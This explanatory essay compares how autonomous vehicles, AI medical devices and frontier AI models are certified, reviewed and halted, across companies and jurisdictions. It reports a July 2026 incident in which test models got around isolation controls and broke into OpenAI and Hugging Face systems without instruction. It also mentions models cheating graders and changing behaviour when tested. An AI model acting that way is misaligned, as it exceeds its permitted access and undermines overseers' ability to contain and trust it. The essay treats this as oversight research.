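Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars are as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show that they are no worse. Waymo has driven 271 million, and there were deaths in that time. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car killed someone when it ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo also updated its software many times over those miles, so they aren't a test of the current version.

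### The UN rules and Britain's unfinished scheme

On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A UN official expects them to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation will bind the parties to the underlying agreement that have neither objected nor declined to apply it, according to a July notice (United Nations, 2026).

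Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes what the draft requires of manufacturers. A manufacturer must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence to show that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also show that its simulations and track tests are credible, and have auditors check how it manages safety. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles, which have to record safety data, and report "critical and significant occurrences".

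According to minutes of the forum's March session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules depend more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits a technology that no fixed set of tests could cover, but it gives national authorities a lot of discretion, because judging whether a safety argument is good enough is much harder than checking whether a car stopped in time. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

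Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not yet put most of it into practice. The law firm CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A vehicle will first need type approval, which will include the UN rules and the safety case they require. It will then need an authorisation showing that it can drive itself safely and legally. The government still has to consult on the details of authorisation.

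The safety standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on ten draft principles, explains that this is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Beating the average, as Waymo does, isn't quite enough. The department expects to judge the standard mainly by behaviour, such as spotting hazards early and staying within the vehicle's limits. It decided against a numerical target because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and because crash figures arrive only after a vehicle has been authorised.

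Once vehicles are in use, a regulator will be able to demand data and impose sanctions, and the transport secretary must publish an annual report on the fleet's performance. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the final principles for approval in 2027.

Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to run automated passenger services before the full scheme takes effect. Under the Act, the permit names the area and vehicles and lasts at most five years. It is closer to a provisional certificate than California's permit is, because the operator has to apply again when it expires. But Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator had completed even the first stage in London by early September. Uber and the British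 company Wayve had just launched a service there under ordinary private-hire rules, with a licensed driver ready to take over.

In London, the government can't issue a permit without the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) records politicians' doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's complex roads. The government's draft principles likewise call for comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable places. Waymo's American record should count as some evidence of safety in London, but someone has to justify how much weight it gets.

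### Changes to medical software that the FDA approves in advance

An improved version of an AI medical device may need a new FDA review, which can take months. California avoids this problem for automated vehicles by leaving software off its list of changes that need new approval. For medical devices, US law has since December 2022 let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application if each one passes the agreed tests.

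In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change specifically enough to test. They should also set out a protocol covering where new data will come from, how they will retrain the model, what score the new version must reach and how they will release the update to users. Finally, they should assess the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

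The table sketches an invented plan for software that marks possible cancer on images of prostate tissue.

| Proposed change | In the plan? | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms | Yes | On 1,000 unseen images, it must raise fewer false alarms and find at least as many cancers as the cleared version |
| Accept images from a second type of scanner | Yes | Results for the same tissue on both scanners must agree at least 98% of the time |
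| Estimate how aggressive a cancer is | No | This is a new medical purpose |
| Examine breast tissue | No | This is a different disease, which the original evidence doesn't cover |

If a version fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover changes that give the device a new intended use. The FDA gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. The manufacturer could retrain the software under the plan so that it raises fewer false alarms, but adding a function that predicts instability 15 minutes ahead would require a new review.

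Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. The law allows that comparison only with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not with a version later changed under a plan, so a series of slightly worse updates can't become the standard for the next device.

Only a small minority of the well over 1,000 AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised have such a plan, and most were authorised before the agency finished its guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer also has to know, before the product is on sale, which improvements it will want later. It can more easily foresee the need to support a new scanner than an ability nobody has thought of yet.

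### What happens after approval

Several studies suggest that monitoring of medical AI is weaker than its approval process. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. If so many faults appear in the first year, a first review after five years would come too late.

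Much of the monitoring falls to hospitals. In a survey of American hospitals published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias.

Local checks can reveal poor performance. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's records. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model was part of a records system, and the FDA had not reviewed it as a device. But an approved model could also perform poorly at a particular hospital, because patients, equipment and practices differ between hospitals.

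### A safety case for one hospital's workflow

Paige Prostate is an AI system that helps pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, find cancer in prostate biopsies. The FDA authorised it in 2021. In the study behind that decision, 16 pathologists examined images with and without the system, and on average they detected cancer 7.3% more often when they used it. The system has also met the British requirements for sale.

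Researchers in the ARTICULATE PRO project, which studied its use in British hospitals, argued that this approval wasn't enough for a hospital to start using it. Approval gives confidence in how the company developed the product, but the way a hospital fits the product into its work can create new hazards. The researchers mapped the clinical workflow around the system, analysed the workflow's hazards and risks, and used that analysis to build a deployment safety case. This gives the hospital a basis for deciding whether to use the system and for monitoring it afterwards.

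An assessment of the AI alone would miss hazards that arise in the rest of the workflow. Laboratory staff cut and stain the tissue, a scanner turns the slide into an image, the AI marks suspicious areas, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis. A blurred scan could hide a tumour from an AI that works perfectly, and a software link could attach a result to the wrong patient. A pathologist under pressure might look only at the marked areas, which would make a cancer that the AI misses more likely to go unnoticed than before the hospital bought the system.

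The hospital can monitor something related to each hazard, such as how often scans are blurred, records are mismatched, or pathologists disagree with the AI. If disagreement falls, the AI may have improved or the pathologists may have stopped checking its results. To find out which, the hospital could have a second pathologist examine a sample of cases without seeing the AI's result.

A single hospital sees too few missed cancers to detect a problem quickly. Suppose second readings usually reveal one missed cancer a month, and that after the laboratory changes its stain they reveal three. If nothing had changed, three or more would still occur by chance in about 8% of months, so one bad month is weak evidence. Nine or more in three months would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The hospital would therefore have good evidence of a problem after a quarter, but several patients would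 already have had a wrong result. The laboratory could avoid this by testing the new stain on old samples before using it, so a change of stain should trigger re-certification.

The coding agent's hidden route to production through customers' scripts is the same kind of hazard. The developer can't map every customer's workflow in detail, so each customer should have to complete its own short safety case before its staff start using the agent. It would mainly cover who approves merges, what runs automatically on a test branch and which passwords the customer's scripts can access.

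### How well this fits general-purpose models

A driverless taxi and a system that finds prostate cancer each have one intended use, so a regulator can list the changes that need approval and recognise when a company proposes a new use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a change control plan for the whole model would be too vague to test. A plan for one product built on the model is more realistic. The coding agent's plan could cover adding another programming language, with a test for it, but not giving the agent access to production.

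Outcomes are also easier to count in these fields. A collision leaves damage, and often a police report and an injured person who complains. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually. By contrast, a security flaw in the agent's code may go unnoticed for years, and someone who gets a chatbot's help with an attack has good reason to hide it. A company can't estimate how often harms like these occur just by dividing the number of reports by the amount of use.

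Waymo can compare its safety record with that of millions of human drivers on the same streets. The coding agent's developer could make a similar comparison by having specialists audit merges from the agent and from human programmers without knowing which is which. If they found serious flaws in 4 of 1,000 human merges and 2 of 1,000 agent merges, the difference would favor the agent but wouldn't be statistically significant. The same rates in 10,000 merges from each group would be significant. Even the larger audit would cover only ordinary flaws, not a fault that reaches every customer at once.

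Some harms have no useful human baseline. For example, there are no data on how often a person with the abilities of a frontier model causes a catastrophe. For such harms, a licence modelled on California's would give the regulator good powers to restrict a product, but there would be no equivalent of the mileage and crash statistics that support Waymo's permit.

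## Who reviews frontier AI safety cases and who can stop a deployment

As of December 2026, no public body in Britain, the European Union or the United States certifies frontier models. Developers write the safety arguments, usually choose who reviews them, and decide whether to release a model.

China has something closer to a licence. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must first carry out a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. But the assessment mostly concerns the model's output, such as banned political content, and the company doesn't have to argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe.

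### OpenAI's procedure for training runs

OpenAI has a written review procedure for training that lets several people stop work, but it does not cover deployment. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any such training continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because unpredictable new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as engineers are about aircraft or reactors.

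According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents have to cover how the company trains, contains and monitors the model. Staff check the training data and use AI agents to find exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. They track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. They also keep a tamper-proof record of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

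Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, separately estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read it, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.

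Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If staff find a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. The coding agent's certificate needs this kind of re-certification trigger.

OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Otherwise, a misaligned model could still influence the next one after a company has stopped it. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

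Several vetoes help most when the people holding them notice different problems. Suppose each of three leaders would catch half of all bad safety cases. If their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 87.5%. If they all read the same summary and trust the same test results, the figure could be close to 50%. The dissent report matters because it gives the leaders something to read that the training team didn't write.

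But all of these people work for the company whose training they would delay. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's oversight bodies that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Still, a dissent report is of little use if its author expects to be punished for writing it.

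OpenAI covers deployment in other documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies to models the company has released and to some models in internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. If OpenAI sold the invented coding agent, the September guidelines would apply to the underlying model's training but would not give anyone a veto over the agent's permissions or its expansion from 5,000 users to 20,000.

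### Review at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts review the company's Risk Reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic appoints experts without major conflicts of interest, shows them a version of the report with few or no redactions, and lets them publish their criticism. That criticism can embarrass the company, but the reviewers can't block a release. METR's reviews of two reports came out when the models those reports covered were already in use, so at best the reviews could influence the next decision.

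The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. When a model reaches one, the company must write a safety case before an external launch. The 2025 version extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the rule that corporate governance bodies must review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

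This approach puts effort where the danger is greatest, but it depends on noticing that a model has reached the threshold. If the company's tests underestimate the model, nobody has to write a safety case. Google also makes the decision internally.

### Limited releases

Developers have begun to restrict who can use their strongest models, the part of provisional certification they have adopted most readily. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. In November 2026 it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

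A hold reduces the number of people who can attack a model's safeguards and gives the company time to repair them. It also makes the trial group easier to study, since Anthropic knows who its verified users are. But no one outside the company decides when the hold ends. Anthropic set the condition, will judge whether it has met it, and loses sales until it decides that it has. For the coding agent, a comparable hold would be a promise not to go beyond 5,000 users until the misuse filter is good enough. A certificate would name the score the filter has to reach and the person outside the company who checks it.

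OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows why limits on public release aren't enough. During the company's cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no customer was involved.

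### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses and risk assessments. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the report includes third-party evaluations. The law doesn't require developers to commission these evaluations, so a company can comply by disclosing that no third party was involved.

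Companies also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. ZwillGen, another law firm, describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their reasoning. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

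California's Business and Professions Code (2026), § 22757.15, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. A developer can incur the penalty by breaking its own framework, so a promise to withhold a dangerous model has some legal force in California, but a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. The law gives no official the power to block a release.

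The legislature chose this deliberately. Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe the aim as transparency and say that safety will partly depend on developers taking due care. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step because governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. They don't regard SB 53 as the final form of American regulation, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

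The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. When the law takes effect in January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Singer and colleagues also count Illinois among the states that have followed California.

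There is still no federal equivalent. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company wants mandatory national safety requirements and will support state laws until Congress acts. The federal government can restrict access to a model even without such requirements. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* mentions recent American restrictions on some models, including Anthropic's. Such restrictions can stop a deployment, but they don't show that the government has reviewed its safety.

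### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four jurisdictions compared here. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

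None of this is certification in advance. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice sends the Commission a report on its model around the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the report is weak, the Commission has to notice, investigate and act while people are using the model. The Commission's power over the market stops at the EU's borders, so a developer could keep using a withdrawn model in its American offices.

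| Jurisdiction | What a frontier developer must provide | Official power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation; no power to block |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar documents, with incident reports within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; no power to block |
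| European Union | Risk assessments and documentation; a model report from companies that signed the code | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| United Kingdom | Nothing under a law specific to frontier models | No specific power |

### What British MPs and Microsoft propose

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' permission to test frontier models. After the July incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether developers were testing models thoroughly before deployment (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

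A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from current representatives of four big developers (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

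The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release, no independent party has to verify their claims, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The institute has no legal right to see a model before release, and it can't compel a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety. Other gaps concern internal use, the release of model weights that nobody can recall, and protection for whistleblowers.

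To close these gaps, the committee wants targeted laws alongside a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also says that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The government would then choose the number in a safety case's objective, which developers now choose for themselves. But companies in America and China build most of the leading models. Britain could refuse them access to British customers, but it couldn't stop them from training models abroad.

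Microsoft reached similar conclusions in December. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that the law require government testing before the release of models at "the true frontier", in addition to tests by the company and qualified outsiders. It also recommends that legislation give governments graduated powers before a crisis. An official might begin by asking for more information or tests, then impose conditions on deployment, and at the extreme restrict the developer's access to computing power. A regulator could then narrow the coding agent's certificate without having to choose between doing nothing and shutting the agent down.

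For systems where failure would have grave consequences, Microsoft also wants a "safety brake" outside the model's control that can pause, isolate or terminate it. Legal proposals can miss the need for such a brake, but an order to stop only works if somebody has built and tested one. Much would depend on who decides which models are at the frontier. Microsoft has a stake in that decision because it sells both AI products and computing power.

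### A design for public certification

*Certified Safe* described in 2024 how a public certificate might work. A company would need a training authorisation before using more than a set amount of computation to train a model. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that it had agreed safety and security measures in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would propose an experiment to meet each one. The company would run the experiments after training and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a deployment card, which would set out the legal conditions of use and the safety duties that continue after release.

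The card resembles a certified operating region, but the company wouldn't have to renew it regularly. The proposal takes this from aviation's type certificates, which don't expire. An aircraft's faults tend to turn up in maintenance, but people who find a way past a model's safeguards may keep it to themselves, so a regulator could go a long time without learning that the original safety case had failed. A permanent card would be safer if its conditions required the company to repeat the original experiments at set intervals with new attack methods, though this would effectively be a regular renewal.

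The proposal also draws on American drug law. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that a company's laboratory had approved after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The 1938 law that followed required evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962. A short deadline favours the applicant when the reviewer is slow. METR took longer than 60 days to review one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so an AI regulator working to the 1938 deadline would have approved that section by default.

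*Certified Safe* acknowledges several obstacles. A company might use a model internally without permission, and a threshold based on computation might cover models that are safe. Regulation could also slow American developers down, so the paper recommends research on reducing the burden. Its most urgent recommendations, which would be useful even under a different scheme, are to improve evaluation techniques, start defining the conditions for release, and develop ways to track large-scale computation.

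### Should permission depend on a safety case?

In 2026 safety cases became part of the debate over "pacing", the idea that developers should slow frontier AI enough for safety work to keep up. Korbak and colleagues report that some 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it. In late November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not say where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check.

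Supporters of safety cases argue that the developer knows the most about its model and profits from it, so it should have to show that the model is safe before it goes on the market. They also argue that a written case lets other people check its assumptions. DeepMind's scheming case is some evidence for this, since outsiders could find its false assumption because DeepMind had written it down and published it. But their finding came too late to affect a release, and nobody had to act on it.

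Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a form of pacing in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the industry continue, and companies would probably carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Westover doesn't object to assessing risk itself.

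A supporter can answer, correctly in principle, that a scheme which presumes models unsafe should refuse a dangerous model when nobody can make a safety case for it. Westover's objection is about what auditors will do in practice, when billions of dollars are at stake and they have no agreed standard to cite if they refuse.

Pressure on an auditor can make its approval much less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five models submitted for review is dangerous. A strict auditor approves 10% of the dangerous models and 80% of the safe ones, so about 3% of approved models are dangerous. An auditor under pressure approves 80% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones, so about 17% of approved models are dangerous, only slightly below the 20% among those submitted. Both auditors issue the same certificate, and if it persuades customers to give models approved under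 pressure more access, the review may do more harm than having none.

Nobody can yet say what kind of auditor a real scheme would produce. A regulator could find out by adding safety cases with planted flaws to the real ones auditors review and counting how many of the flaws they catch. It could also track how often auditors refuse or narrow an application, though a low refusal rate might mean that companies apply only when they are ready.

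### Dangers outside deployment

Westover also argues that deployment is the wrong stage at which to slow AI development. A thief could steal a model, or the recipe for making one, from a company that has released nothing. And if developers wait until a model is too dangerous to deploy, they may not be able to slow down as quickly as they expected. Promising to stop later is also less convincing to rivals and foreign governments than accepting a costly slowdown now, so relying on such a promise makes an international agreement harder to reach.

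The Hugging Face incident supports the first part of this argument, since the harm happened during internal tests. But the argument works mainly against schemes that begin at release. OpenAI's guidelines apply before training continues, and *Certified Safe* requires security measures before training starts. Either could make a company argue both that thieves can't take the model and that customers can use it safely. A company may not be able to honestly argue that its model is safe from theft by a determined foreign government, and Westover thinks current security is far too weak.

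If a bad result in a demanding test can hold up a product, a company has a reason to run fewer demanding tests, and earlier permission doesn't solve this problem. Westover worries that people would then have a false sense of security about what the models can do. The remedy is to require the tests and, as with near misses, to penalise concealment more heavily than bad results.

As a stopgap, Westover would prefer rules that don't require anyone to judge a safety argument. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or face a cap on the computing power they devote to that research. An inspector can check a model's age far more easily than its goals. But a fixed delay treats safe and dangerous models alike, and a dangerous model may still be dangerous when the delay ends. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to secure the model, study it or build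 defences, and deciding whether they have done enough again requires a safety case.

Westover also admits the opposite risk, that safety cases could delay development so long that an adversary gets ahead or people lose benefits. Both risks come from the lack of an agreed standard of proof. An auditor who doesn't know how much evidence is enough can be talked into approving anything, or can keep asking for more.

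The objection is weakest for narrow deployments. Showing that the coding agent's account lacks permission to write to production requires no theory of the model's goals, and an outsider can check it in an afternoon. The objection is strongest for a general release of the most capable model, where the argument has to cover every user and every request. A reviewer could reasonably certify the narrow deployment and refuse the general release. This wouldn't control the pace of AI development, Westover's main concern, so limits on internal research might also be necessary.

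### Making a bad safety case harder to approve

Independent reviewers are the most common remedy, but their independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them and what they can see. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved work it hadn't properly checked. A company that can replace its reviewer after a bad report tends to end up with a lenient one. A regulator could collect a fee from developers and assign the reviewers itself. It would also need enough reviewers who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers or used to.

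A risk case, in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous, counters the developer's habit of looking for reassuring evidence. OpenAI's dissent report is a small version of one. The second team needs access and time comparable to the developer's. If the developer spends six months on the safety case and gives one colleague a week to attack it, the result will mostly reflect the difference in resources. Someone can write an alarming story about almost any model, so the person deciding needs to ask which of the safety case's claims the risk case has undermined. For the coding agent, "a script might contain a production password" is a useful objection because someone can check the scripts.

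Publishing the reasoning lets people examine it whom neither the developer nor the regulator would have thought to ask. It also makes it harder for a company to change its argument after an incident. Some details have to stay private, since a full account of how a misuse filter failed would help attackers. The coding agent's developer could publish its claims, assumptions, thresholds and test scores, and show the successful attack phrases only to reviewers. The published part should include a note from the reviewers on whether the private evidence supports the published claims, because otherwise a company could easily use redactions to hide its weakest evidence.

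Liability, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to understand the model before release. If the coding agent's developer has to pay whenever an unapproved change destroys a customer's data, it has a reason to find the passwords in the scripts, and its insurer may insist that it does. This works fairly well for losses that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to afford, but badly for catastrophes. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm, and compensation can't help people who have died.

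Lawmakers could make developers liable for what their safety cases claim, and not only for the damage their systems cause. SB 53 already penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If the coding agent's developer certified that it had scanned every customer's scripts but had scanned only half, it would owe a penalty as soon as someone found out. The penalty would have to be much higher than $1 million to deter a large company. It should apply to dishonest or careless claims, but not to careful ones that turned out to be wrong. If careful mistakes were penalised too, companies would have lawyers write their safety cases and claim as little as possible.
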